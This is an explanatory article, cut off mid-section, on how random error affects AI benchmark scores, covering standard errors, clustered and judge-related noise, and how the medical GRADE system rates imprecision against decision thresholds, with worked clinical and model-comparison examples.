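# Imprecision in AI benchmark results: sample sizes, error bars and decision thresholds

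## What a benchmark score estimates and why it is uncertain

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, and a method for grading the answers, which researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. The headline result is usually the percentage of items the model got right. That percentage is uncertain even when the work is done carefully. A different and equally good set of items would have produced a somewhat different percentage, and on many benchmarks so would asking the same questions again. Uncertainty that comes from random error is called imprecision. Clinical trials have the same problem, and medicine uses a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to decide when random error is large enough to lower trust in the evidence.

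A benchmark score is exact for the questions on the test, but uncertain as an estimate of how the model would do on similar questions. If a model gets 31 of 50 chemistry questions right, its score on those 50 is exactly 62%. But people usually care about chemistry questions of that sort in general, most of which nobody has ever written down, and 62% is an estimate of how the model would do on them. Miller (2024) builds a statistical treatment on this idea in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, regarding the questions as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population and trying to infer the average score over that population. Anthropic's plain-language companion, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), describes the aim as measuring skill independent of the "luck of the draw".

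The draw is hypothetical, because people write benchmark questions rather than sampling them from an existing pool. The population is therefore something like "questions resembling these, and about as hard as these", which may be much narrower than chemistry. Sometimes there is no need to assume a draw. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where the aim is to measure performance on those specific questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has names for the two targets. Its *New Report*, which summarises *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set and generalized accuracy as performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals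 for generalized accuracy are wider because they have to allow for which questions were included in the set. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while the same data leave it open whether they differ in generalized accuracy.

### The same score on 50 questions and on 100

The standard error puts a number on this uncertainty. It is the standard deviation the score would show if someone could repeat the exercise many times with fresh questions. For items marked simply right or wrong, the formula in Miller is

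$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the share correct and *n* the number of items. At 62% correct, 50 questions give a standard error of 6.9 percentage points and 100 questions give 4.9.

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. The "95%" describes the method, which produces intervals that contain the true value about 95 times in 100 when repeated on fresh draws. For a score of 31 out of 50, the interval is roughly 49% to 75%. The Wilson interval, which is slightly better for small samples, is 48% to 74%. It recomputes the standard error for each candidate true value, while the simple formula computes it once, at the observed score. For 62 out of 100, the Wilson interval is 52% to 71%.

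Whether that difference matters depends on how the result will be used. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model whose true accuracy on such questions is above 50%. Then 50% is a decision threshold, the value at which the conclusion or action changes. *GRADE guidelines 6. Rating the quality of evidence* (2011) gives a test for medical guidelines, which is to ask whether doctors would act differently if the true value were at the upper end of the interval rather than the lower end. With 50 questions, the developer would act differently, because a true accuracy of 74% calls for the safeguards and one of 48% doesn't. With 100 questions, both ends of the interval are above 50%, so the developer would add the safeguards in either case.

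A model with a true accuracy of exactly 50% would, by luck, get 31 or more out of 50 right about 6% of the time, and 62 or more out of 100 right about 1% of the time. For a score of 62%, the lower end of the interval rises above 50% at around 65 questions. The model itself is the same at 60 questions as at 70, and a lower end of 49.5% supports nearly the same conclusion as one of 50.5%.

Low scores call for the same caution. A model that gets 22 out of 50 questions right scores 44%, which is below the threshold, but its interval runs from 31% to 58%. Its true accuracy could therefore be high enough that it should have triggered the safeguards.

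The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. At a score near 62%, an interval of plus or minus 5 points needs about 360 questions, and plus or minus 1 point needs about 9,000. These figures assume that the questions are independent. MGSM, a school mathematics benchmark, has 2,500 items, but these are 250 problems translated into different languages, and a model that fails a problem in one language is more likely to fail it in another. When Miller allowed for this with real model data, the standard error on MGSM rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

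### Where the random error comes from

The chemistry example most clearly shows the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. This uncertainty affects even a model that always gives the same answer to the same question. Wang imagines two such models answering the same 100 true-or-false questions, with one getting 50 right and the other 52. Either score would typically change by about 5 on a new set of 100 questions, so a gap of 2 is no reason to think the second model is better.

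Most current models pick their words partly at random, so a question answered correctly on one run may be answered incorrectly on the next. The variance of a score (the square of its standard error) is the sum of a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from randomness in the answers. In a hypothetical example from Miller, question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, and two thirds of the variance comes from the answers. Repetition reduces only that part, so asking every question twice and averaging removes a third of the total variance, and no amount of repetition can remove more than two thirds. Wang found a similar pattern in real results across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models, with both models in a pair answering the same questions. Noise from the answers was usually larger than noise from the choice of questions.

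Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words, is an unreliable way to get rid of the answer noise. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network for AI measurement whose members include the UK, the US, Japan and the EU, warns that outputs still vary at temperature zero, for instance because of how the provider batches requests together. Lowering the temperature can also increase the variance that comes from the questions, which repeated runs can't reduce. A model that would get a true-or-false question right 60% of the time always gets it right at temperature zero, and one that would manage 40% always gets it wrong. In Miller's example, this rounding triples the variance from the questions.

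When a model answers each question once and is marked right or wrong, its score depends partly on chance, both in which questions were chosen and in how the model happened to answer them. The intervals for 31 out of 50 and 62 out of 100 already include both sources of variation, but they don't include noise in the grading.

Grading adds little uncertainty when questions are multiple-choice and have an answer key. But many benchmarks ask for free text, and a second language model, the judge, decides whether the answer was acceptable. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured the effect of judges on AILuminate, a benchmark of whether models respond safely to hazardous requests. Three judges graded 141 responses from four models. Differences in the judges' overall strictness made up 44% of the variance in the average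 score, and their disagreements over particular responses made up another 17%. About 94% of the responses counted as safe, and the judges disagreed over the borderline remainder. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key, the questions by contrast accounted for about 80% of the variance.

Adding items to a benchmark does not reduce judge noise. Ten times as many items will shrink the error from the choice of items, but if one strict judge grades them all, that strictness affects the score as much as before. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) derives the same result for sample sizes: disagreement between judges adds a term to the error that no number of items reduces. Averaging over several judges does reduce it. The usual formula leaves this term out, so it gives an interval that is too narrow, and the shortfall gets worse as the benchmark grows. In Messing's two applications,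 to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

When an evaluation uses only one judge, that judge's error shifts every repetition in the same direction. The error counts as random only in the sense that another evaluator might just as well have picked a different judge.

### Errors that more items do not cure

Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical research, distinguishes imprecision from bias by imagining many replications of the same study. The study is imprecise if the replications' results vary widely, and biased, meaning it has a systematic error, if their results are wrong on average. A confidence interval accounts only for imprecision.

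Leaked questions are the best-known source of systematic error in AI testing. Benchmark questions posted online end up in training data, and a model may then score higher on them than on questions it has never met. If a model's true accuracy is 55%, but a tenth of the benchmark's questions have leaked and it gets all of those right, its expected score is 59.5%. With 50 questions, the interval around the score would usually include the true accuracy. With 10,000 questions, the interval would run from about 58.5% to 60.5%, which is narrow but excludes the true accuracy. The remedy is to keep questions private. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported that in July 2026 NIST started a testing programme with datasets that model developers can't see.

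Weak prompting can instead make a score understate a model's ability. A model may fail a task it can do because the instructions were unclear or the settings gave it too little room to reason. Evaluators use the term "capability elicitation" for drawing out a model's real ability, and NAAIMES warns that tests without it can badly misjudge what a model can do. In a test of dangerous abilities, underestimating the model is arguably worse than overestimating it, because it makes the model look safer than it is.

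Elicitation also reduces precision. An evaluator who tunes prompts on the same items that produce the final score will overstate the result, so NAAIMES advises splitting the benchmark. The guide's rule of thumb, which need not apply to very large benchmarks, is to start by using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the reported score. On a benchmark of 200 items, keeping a quarter for the reported score leaves 50, and a score of 62% again has an interval of 48% to 74%.

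### GRADE in outline

GRADE sorts a body of evidence into four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) defines each level by how confident reviewers are in the estimate. At the high level, they are very confident that the true effect lies close to it, and at the very low level, they think the true effect is probably substantially different. Reviewers can lower the rating by one or two levels for each of five reasons. Risk of bias covers flaws in how the studies were designed or run. Inconsistency means that the studies disagree and nobody can explain why. Evidence is indirect when it concerns different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question. Publication bias arises when unwelcome results are not published. The fifth reason is imprecision. Schünemann and colleagues acknowledge that the levels divide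 a continuum and that two competent reviewers may disagree, but they claim that the system makes reviewers state their judgements openly, so that others can argue with them.

Anyone weighing evidence on AI risk has to make this kind of judgement, with or without a system. A test score may decide whether a developer adds safeguards or a government starts to worry, and NIST warns that poorly stated uncertainty can make it difficult or impossible to base decisions on benchmark results. An interval alone doesn't settle the matter. The range from 48% to 74% is perfectly adequate if the threshold is 30%, and inadequate if it is 50%. GRADE's approach to imprecision joins the interval to the threshold. As an illustration, take the claim that the model's true accuracy is above 50%. A reviewer following GRADE's reasoning would lower the certainty of that claim for imprecision on the 50-question result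 and, going by the interval alone, would leave it as it was on the 100-question result. (The full rule also covers how many levels to go down, and when to distrust a large effect from little data.)

GRADE can only serve as an illustration here, because it was built for treatments. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025), a recent restatement of the essentials, describes its purpose as summarising comparative evidence about alternative care options. GRADE starts randomised trials at high certainty and observational studies of treatments at low, but a benchmark run is neither, so these starting points do not carry over. The threshold is a bigger difficulty. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) bases the line between an important and an unimportant effect on the smallest change that patients would notice as important. A chemistry benchmark has no patients, so a developer, a regulator, a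 customer or someone else has to say what score would change their mind, preferably before seeing the result.

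## How GRADE rates imprecision, worked on two medical reviews

Reviewers who follow GRADE choose a threshold before they judge the width of an interval. In *Core GRADE 2*, Guyatt and colleagues give two options. Reviewers who want to know whether a treatment works at all can use the null, the point at which it does no better and no worse than the alternative. Those who want to know whether it works well enough to matter can use the minimal important difference (MID), the smallest effect that patients would regard as important.

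Reviewers normally compare the threshold with an absolute effect, such as deaths avoided per 1,000 patients. Halving a risk of 2% spares 10 people in 1,000, while halving a risk of 40% spares 200, a difference that would matter to a patient. Trials usually provide a relative risk, which is the risk with the treatment divided by the risk without it. Reviewers combine this with an estimate of the risk without treatment, called the baseline risk, to calculate the absolute effect.

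To choose an MID, reviewers must judge how much a death, a stroke or a week of pain matters to the people concerned, and there is little evidence on that. Some reviewers therefore prefer to use the null as the threshold and leave the value judgement to the panels that write treatment guidelines.

### From the threshold to the claim

The point estimate (the single best figure from the pooled trials) then determines the target of the rating, the claim whose certainty the reviewers will rate. With the MID as threshold, the claim is that the treatment has an important effect if the estimate is larger than the MID, and little or no effect if it is smaller. With the null as threshold, the claim is that the treatment has some benefit or some harm, depending on which side of zero the estimate falls.

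An estimate very close to zero must be handled differently. Suppose a treatment leads to 1 fewer death per 1,000, with an interval from 3 fewer to 1 more. That is a precise finding that the treatment makes hardly any difference. Zeng, Hultcrantz and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that rating certainty in a benefit would be misleading here, and that it would be wrong to penalise a narrow interval merely for crossing zero. Reviewers should instead rate their certainty that the treatment has little or no effect, which does require an MID.

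Reviewers then rate down for imprecision if the interval crosses the threshold, and usually don't if it doesn't. A claim of little or no effect has two thresholds, the MID for benefit and the MID for harm, and reviewers rate down if the interval crosses either one.

### Corticosteroids for pneumonia

Guyatt and colleagues work through a review of corticosteroids (anti-inflammatory drugs) for people who caught pneumonia outside hospital. In the pooled randomised trials, there were 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients with the drugs, with a 95% interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. If the trials have no other weaknesses, the evidence starts at high certainty.

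With the null as threshold, the whole interval shows a benefit, so the reviewers don't rate down. With an MID of 10 deaths per 1,000, the estimated reduction of 29 is larger than the MID, so the claim is that corticosteroids reduce deaths by an important amount. But the interval includes reductions as small as 6, which are unimportant by this standard, so the reviewers rate down. One level seems right, because even the unfavourable end of the interval is a small benefit. With an MID of 5, the smallest reduction in the interval exceeds the threshold by one death per 1,000, so the certainty stays high.

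The pneumonia trials are the same each time and only the claim changes, so any judgment of how precise the evidence is has to specify the claim.

In a guideline, the threshold may also depend on a treatment's drawbacks. *GRADE guidelines 6. Rating the quality of evidence* describes an invented drug that prevents 13 strokes per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 20. If the drug is cheap and harmless, a panel might recommend it for preventing as few as 5 strokes per 1,000, and the evidence is precise enough because the whole interval is above 5. If the drug is toxic, the panel might require at least 10, and the same evidence is too imprecise because the interval extends below 10.

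Evidence from a large trial can also be rated down for imprecision. One trial compared clopidogrel with aspirin in 19,185 patients at risk of heart attacks and strokes, and found a relative risk of 0.91 with an interval from 0.83 to 0.99. At 0.99, the benefit would have been too small to justify using clopidogrel, which was expensive at the time. The 2011 article therefore rated the evidence down one level, despite nearly 2,000 heart attacks, strokes and similar events.

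### One level or two

Each level of certainty comes with standard wording for readers who won't study the numbers. Guyatt and colleagues give these versions for a benefit:

| Certainty | Wording with the null as threshold | Wording with the MID as threshold |
|---|---|---|
| High | The treatment has a benefit | The treatment has an important benefit |
| Moderate | The treatment likely has a benefit | The treatment likely has an important benefit |
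| Low | The treatment may have a benefit | The treatment may have an important benefit |
| Very low | We are very uncertain whether it has a benefit | We are very uncertain whether it has a benefit |

If the estimate is smaller than the MID, "little to no benefit" takes the place of "an important benefit".

Reviewers who can't decide whether to rate the evidence down one level or two ask whether they would rather tell patients that the treatment "likely" has the effect or that it "may" have it. They also check whether the interval crosses more than one threshold, especially whether it includes both an important benefit and an important harm.

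The second review, based on a single trial, compared a reduced dose of corticosteroids with the standard dose in patients with vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The reduced dose led to 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, with an interval from 60 fewer to 36 more. With an MID of 10 per 1,000, the claim being rated is that the lower dose importantly reduces deaths. The interval crosses the MID for benefit, which lowers the certainty by one level. It also crosses the MID for harm, so Guyatt and colleagues rate down a second level. With no other problems, the certainty is low. A doctor could tell patients that the lower dose may importantly reduce deaths, but saying that it likely does would be hard to defend when a serious increase is still plausible.

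*GRADE Guidance 34* (Zeng, Brignardello-Petersen and colleagues, 2022) rates two results on corticosteroids for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and lowers the first by one level and the second by two. It uses an MID of 5 deaths per 1,000 for both. The first result was 22 fewer deaths per 1,000, with an interval from 41 fewer to none. It loses one level because the interval extends only slightly below the MID and includes no harm, so a mistaken recommendation would not expose patients to a lethal drug. The second result, for deaths within about a month, was 18 fewer per 1,000, with an interval from 41 fewer to 8 more, and it loses two levels.

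Reviewers can also rate down two levels when the interval crosses only one threshold, if it goes far enough past it. In the same patients, corticosteroids led to 5 more strokes per 1,000, with an interval from 3 fewer to 43 more. Because 5 is below the MID of 10, the claim being rated is that the drugs have little or no effect on strokes. The interval includes only the MID for harm, but Zeng and colleagues rated down two levels because strokes are serious and 43 more per 1,000 would be many.

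### Large effects from too few patients

An interval can clear every threshold and still be unreliable if it is based on few events. The 2011 article describes a trial of bisoprolol, a beta blocker used to treat heart conditions, in 112 patients having blood vessel surgery. Of the 59 who took it, 2 died or had a heart attack, compared with 18 of the 53 who didn't. The interval for the relative risk ran from 0.02 to 0.41, so even its upper end meant a 59% reduction. But the trial recorded only 20 events. If five of the events in the untreated group had happened in the treated group instead, the result would have lost its statistical significance, and the estimated reduction would have fallen from 90% to 52%.

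Early results as striking as this often fail to hold up. Researchers test thousands of treatments, many of them first in small trials, and a few will look spectacular by luck alone. Investigators are tempted to stop those trials early, before more data can balance out the luck. Small trials are also more likely to put healthier patients in one group by chance. Larger trials later refuted the apparent benefits of magnesium and of nitrates after heart attacks.

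GRADE therefore has a second check, for results that clear the threshold but seem implausibly large. Guyatt and colleagues apply it to yes-or-no outcomes such as death when the relative reduction is above 40%, and possibly when it is above 30%. Whether the check applies depends on the baseline risk. For pneumonia, 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 is a 29% reduction if 100 in 1,000 would have died without corticosteroids, but 58% if only 50 would have.

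The check compares the number of patients in all the trials together with the optimal information size (OIS), which is the number that one adequately powered trial would need. For a yes-or-no outcome, a standard formula for the size of each group is

$$n = (z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ is the baseline risk and *p*₂ the risk with treatment. The two *z* values come from the normal curve. A 5% significance level gives 1.96, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, gives 0.84. The square of their sum is about 7.85. Take a baseline risk of 10% and a relative reduction of 25%, which brings the risk down to 7.5%:

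$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{0.0900 + 0.0694}{0.025^2} \approx 2{,}000$$

The OIS is thus about 2,000 people per group, or 4,000 altogether, of whom about 350 would have the event.

The 25% in this calculation is an assumption, and reviewers should not replace it with the effect that the trials found. If they did, a reduction from 10% to 1% would need only about 100 people per group, so more exaggerated results would meet the sample size requirement more easily.

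The OIS rises steeply when events are rare. Six trials of beta blockers in surgery, with 10,889 patients, found that the drugs roughly doubled the risk of stroke. At a baseline risk of 1%, the OIS is 43,586 patients. The 2011 article nevertheless advised against rating down, because chance is unlikely to produce badly matched groups when each has more than 5,000 patients. It also suggested not rating down whenever the baseline risk is below 5% and the trials have a total of at least 4,000 patients.

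### Shortcuts for the size check

Reviewers can sometimes skip the OIS calculation for a yes-or-no outcome. They divide the upper end of the interval for the relative risk by the lower end, and if the result is 3 or more, they consider rating down two levels. For odds ratios, a related measure, the limit is 2.5. If the result is below the limit, they calculate the OIS and rate down one level if the sample is smaller than that. According to Zeng and colleagues, the limits come from simulations in which intervals this wide occurred only when the sample was far below the OIS, for any reasonable baseline risk and effect.

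A rough calculation supports this. In the example with a 10% baseline risk, trials that just reached the OIS would give a ratio of about 1.5, while trials with a ratio of 3 would have about a seventh of the required patients. The ratio for bisoprolol is about 20. A review of antibiotics to prevent fatal infections in patients with low white blood cell counts had an interval from 0.21 to 0.69, a ratio of 3.3. It included 1,022 patients, and the OIS was about 6,400.

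For outcomes on a scale, such as pain or days in hospital, the OIS depends on the MID and on the standard deviation, which measures how much patients differ from one another. The choice of standard deviation can determine whether a review has enough patients to meet the OIS. In a review of corticosteroids for flare-ups of chronic lung disease, the trials had 602 patients and the reviewers wanted to detect a difference of one day in hospital. Depending on which standard deviation from the available studies was used, the OIS was 364, 636 or 754 patients.

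Reviewers who lack a trustworthy MID or standard deviation can use a rule of thumb of 800 patients, 400 in each group. A trial needs roughly that many to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, conventionally called a small effect. The 2011 article put the total for this effect at 400, half of what the formula gives, and the later guidance uses 800. If the evidence includes fewer than 30% of the patients the OIS requires, or 240 under the rule of thumb, reviewers consider lowering the certainty rating by two levels.

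None of these numbers applies directly to AI benchmarks, but a power calculation for comparing two models can serve the same purpose as the OIS.

### How the rule changed

In the earliest version, the amount of data came first. Guyatt, Kunz and Oxman proposed in *Arriving at a bottom line for evidence quality* (2007) that evidence on a yes-or-no outcome should keep its rating only if the trials reached the OIS or had more than 300 events. Evidence that met this requirement could still lose a level if the interval included both no effect and a relative change of more than 25% in either direction. The 300-event threshold was a convenient substitute for the OIS, and slightly lenient in the example above, which needs about 350.

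In 2011 GRADE split the rule in two. Guideline panels were to compare the interval with a decision threshold first and then check the OIS. Systematic reviewers, who summarise the evidence without recommending anything, were to start from the OIS and not use decision thresholds, on the grounds that value judgements were not their job. Taking off two levels was for extreme cases, such as an 11-patient trial of probiotics for Crohn's disease where the interval ran from almost half as many recoveries to over 50% more.

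Hultcrantz and colleagues (2017) then asked everyone, including review authors, to state the threshold or range behind a rating. Zeng and colleagues completed the change in 2022 by putting the confidence interval first for reviews as well as guidelines, and using the optimal information size (OIS) only when an effect is implausibly large. They also encouraged reviewers to lower the certainty rating by two levels more often.

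They also allowed rating down by three levels when an interval is so wide that its two ends support very different conclusions. They again use the vasculitis trial as an example. If 60 fewer deaths and 36 more were both regarded as large effects, the certainty could drop from high straight to very low, and the conclusion could be only that the effect is very uncertain, with no need to choose a claim to rate. In their view, deciding how wide the interval must be is a value judgement.

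*GRADE guidance 35*, the companion article by Schünemann, Neumann and colleagues, added thresholds that separate trivial, small, moderate and large effects, for panels that weigh several outcomes against one another. Core GRADE leaves these thresholds out. Guyatt and colleagues found that users struggled with them and gained little from them. Their flow chart also stops at rating down two levels, although Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* question page for users allows three when the data fall far enough short of the OIS. This advice was prompted by a single trial with one event among the treated patients and a handful among the others.

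An independent group of GRADE methodologists developed Core GRADE, and the official working group has not formally endorsed it. The official series has meanwhile gone further with thresholds, and its 42nd article, *GRADE Guidance* (2025), covers how to use them to judge the size of a benefit or harm. There are therefore two current versions of the method, and anyone who borrows it for AI should say which one they are following.

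### A single proportion against several thresholds

The pneumonia and vasculitis reviews both compare two groups of patients, but a benchmark score is a single proportion. The closest GRADE guidance is on medical tests, in *GRADE guidance 37* (Mustafa, El Mikati and colleagues, 2024). It addresses how accurate one test is, for instance what share of the people with a disease it detects.

Reviewers first consider what happens to people after a right or wrong test result. They then set thresholds that separate a very accurate test from an accurate one, an accurate test from an inaccurate one, and so on. They express the test's accuracy as numbers of people correctly and incorrectly diagnosed, and compare the confidence interval with the thresholds. The number of levels they take off the certainty rating depends on how many thresholds the interval appreciably crosses. If it crosses none, they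 check whether the studies together have enough people.

Suppose 100 people in a group have the disease and the test finds 85 of them, with an interval from 78 to 91. The reviewers count a test as accurate if it finds at least 80 and very accurate if it finds at least 90, so they would rate their certainty that this test is accurate but not very accurate. Because the interval includes both thresholds, they could reasonably lower the rating by two levels. If the interval ran from 82 to 88, they would not lower it.

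The same steps work for the chemistry benchmark on which a model answered 62% of questions correctly. Suppose the developer requires some safeguards if the model's true accuracy is above 50% and stricter ones if it is above 70%. The claim is then that the true accuracy is between 50% and 70%.

| Questions | 95% interval | Thresholds crossed | Illustrative deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48% to 74% | 50% and 70% | Two levels |
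| 100 | 52% to 71% | 70% | One level, a close call |
| 360 | 57% to 67% | None | None |

When the only threshold was 50%, the result from 100 questions needed no deduction. Each further threshold makes the claim more specific, so more data is needed to support it.

The comparison with medical tests has limits. A missed disease and a false alarm harm different people, and the guidance treats them separately, whereas a benchmark score usually counts all wrong answers the same. A benchmark also has no obvious null value. On a four-option multiple-choice test, the closest equivalent is the 25% a model would get by guessing.

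### Objections to the thresholds

GRADE guidance has never denied that thresholds depend on values, but it has changed on who should make the value judgements. The 2011 article said panels should use the average judgement of an informed public, acknowledged that evidence of it was scarce, and asked panels to be as explicit and quantitative as they could. By 2022, Zeng and colleagues had concluded that a good systematic review can't avoid value judgements either, so review authors should make them and label them. In *The many roles of decision thresholds*, Schünemann and Sousa-Pinto defend thresholds by arguing that decisions have always relied on them. A very small effect can be statistically significant but unimportant to patients, and only a threshold of importance will show that.

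Acting on any effect above zero is also a choice about what matters, and often a bad one, so the null is not a neutral threshold. That does not show that a particular MID is right, and the pneumonia rating depends on whether 6 deaths avoided per 1,000 are enough. Zeng and colleagues also let reviewers judge whether the end of the interval looks important without setting an exact threshold. Many find this easier, but they make the judgement after seeing the result. That is a greater worry when the raters have a stake in the answer, as a developer does when testing its own model.

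The numerical cut-offs are open to a similar complaint, that they are arbitrary. Guyatt, Kunz and Oxman conceded in 2007 that their criteria involved "some degree of arbitrariness", but argued that reviewers can't be consistent without explicit ones. Zeng and colleagues likewise call their cut-off of 30% to 50% of the OIS arbitrary. To make the cut-offs less rigid, the 2011 article advised reviewers to note close calls, and to rate the evidence down by one level in total, not two, if imprecision and risk of bias are both borderline.

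Clarity Research goes further in its reply to a user about a hypothetical review of 2,950 patients, with a relative risk of death of 0.88 and an interval from 0.75 to 1.13. It favours taking off two levels for imprecision, because a 13% increase in deaths is a substantial possibility. But if the evidence had already lost a level for another reason, and low certainty seemed fairer overall than very low, the reviewers could take off only one. Clarity Research says ratings should reflect the informed overall judgement of the people who make them. This approach avoids some silly results, but the deduction for imprecision then depends on more than imprecision, so a reader can no longer reconstruct it from the interval and the threshold.

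Anttila, Persson and colleagues (2016) raised a more technical objection in *Conclusiveness resolves the conflict between quality of evidence and imprecision in GRADE*. In statistics, an estimate is imprecise when it varies widely from sample to sample, but under GRADE's rules a wide interval can count as more precise than a narrow one. Suppose that 10 extra deaths per 1,000 would be an important harm. An interval from 70 fewer deaths to 10 fewer keeps its rating because it rules out zero effect. An interval from 8 fewer to 12 more is only a third as wide, but it loses a level because it includes both zero effect and an important harm. Yet GRADE's published definition of high certainty was that the true effect lies close to the estimate, so the narrow interval should rate higher.

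Anttila and colleagues proposed two separate steps. Reviewers would first assess how accurate the estimate is, taking bias and random error together, and adjust the interval if they could. Then they would compare the interval with the thresholds and call the result conclusive or inconclusive. Those words are already used this way in trials designed to show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one.

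Schünemann (2016) replied in the same volume of the journal with *Interpreting GRADE's levels of certainty or quality of the evidence*, which treated the criticisms as perceptions of GRADE that needed clarifying. Its subtitle raised the possibility of putting "less emphasis on imprecision". The definition of certainty soon changed in a way that answers much of the objection. Since Hultcrantz's article, and explicitly in Core GRADE, certainty means confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a stated range. An interval from 70 fewer deaths to 10 fewer therefore strongly supports the claim of a benefit, even though it is wide. The word "imprecision" is still misleading, because the rule tests what Anttila and colleagues call conclusiveness.

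A second article, *Challenge of communicating uncertainty in systematic reviews when applying GRADE ratings* (Anttila, Persson and colleagues, 2018), examines what the verbal levels mean in numbers and how decision-makers understand them. The two steroid reviews show why this matters. If random error follows a normal curve and nothing else is known about the treatments, the chance that corticosteroids prevent more than 10 deaths per 1,000 pneumonia patients is about 95%, and the chance that they prevent more than 5 is about 98%. Lowering the MID from 10 to 5 raises the rating from moderate to high, but it raises the probability by only about three percentage points.

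A conclusion can also be rated moderate certainty with much weaker support. Suppose a treatment prevented 11 deaths per 1,000, with an interval from 5 to 17 and an MID of 10. The interval would cross one threshold and include no harm, so reviewers would usually deduct one level and say the treatment "likely" has an important benefit. The probability of an important benefit would be about 63%. If the estimate were 9, with an interval of the same width, they would say the treatment "likely" has little or no benefit, again with a probability of about 63%. The reduced dose in vasculitis also has a roughly two in three probability of an important benefit, but the recommended word for it is "may".

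Part of this is deliberate. The vasculitis result is rated down a second level because the lower dose might do serious harm, which the probability of a benefit doesn't capture. But a reader who sees only "likely" can't tell 63% from 95%, so the estimate, the interval and the threshold have to appear next to the word.

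## Comparing two models on large question sets

People mostly use benchmark scores to see whether one model is better than another. Miller opens with an invented case in which someone has to choose between two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, for work that involves coding and mathematics. Both have scores on three real benchmarks: MATH (mathematical reasoning), HumanEval (Python programming) and MGSM (school mathematics in many languages). Standard errors are in brackets, and differences are Galleon minus Dreadnought.

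| Benchmark | Questions | Galleon | Dreadnought | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 65.5% (0.7) | 63.0% (0.7) | +2.5 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 83.6% (3.2) | 86.7% (3.0) | −3.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 75.3% (1.6) | 78.0% (1.5) | −2.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

The interval for the score difference excludes zero only on MATH, where Galleon scores higher. Dreadnought scores higher on the other two benchmarks, by slightly larger margins than Galleon's on MATH, but either model could be the better one on those. A buyer who looked only at the scores would probably choose Dreadnought.

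If the threshold is zero difference, the claim that Galleon is better at questions like those in MATH would keep its rating under GRADE. The claims that Dreadnought is better at the other two kinds of question would each lose a level. If the buyer wouldn't change models for less than 2 points, the minimal important difference is 2 points. The MATH claim would then lose a level too, because Galleon's true advantage could be as small as 1.2 points.

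The intervals depend on two corrections to the ordinary standard error. Correcting for questions that are related to each other usually widens the interval, while correcting for both models having answered the same questions usually narrows it.

### Questions that come in groups

The formula for right-or-wrong items is a special case of the standard error of a mean, which also works when answers can earn partial credit:

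$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}$$

Here *s*ᵢ is the score on question *i* and *s̄* is the average score. Miller points out that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used the right-or-wrong formula even for partial-credit scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

Both formulas assume independent questions. Reading-comprehension benchmarks break that assumption, because they ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. The clustered standard error adds a term for this:

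$$SE_{clustered} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} d_i \, d_j}$$

Here *d*ᵢ is the score on question *i* minus the average score, and the sum covers every pair of questions from the same group. If a model tends to do well on both questions in a pair or badly on both, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the model always gets the questions in a group all right or all wrong, each group counts as a single observation. If scores within a group are unrelated, the extra term is about zero.

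The size of the correction varied a lot in real results from Anthropic models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. DROP therefore gives only about as much precision in estimating a model's score as 1,030 independent questions would. On RACE-H, which has 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages, the standard error rose by only a tenth.

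In the Galleon example, this correction changes one of the three conclusions. Without it, the standard error on MGSM would be 0.9 points for each model, and the interval for the difference would run from about −4.7 to −0.7. Dreadnought would seem clearly better at multilingual mathematics, but only because the analysis counted translations of the same problem as independent questions.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how much grouping matters in practice by repeatedly drawing test sets from a large pool of results. The pool came from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns school mathematics questions into templates and fills each one with many names and numbers. Every test set had 100 problems answered by the same small model, but the problems came from fewer and fewer templates. Coverage is the share of 95% intervals that contained the score on the whole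 pool.

| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

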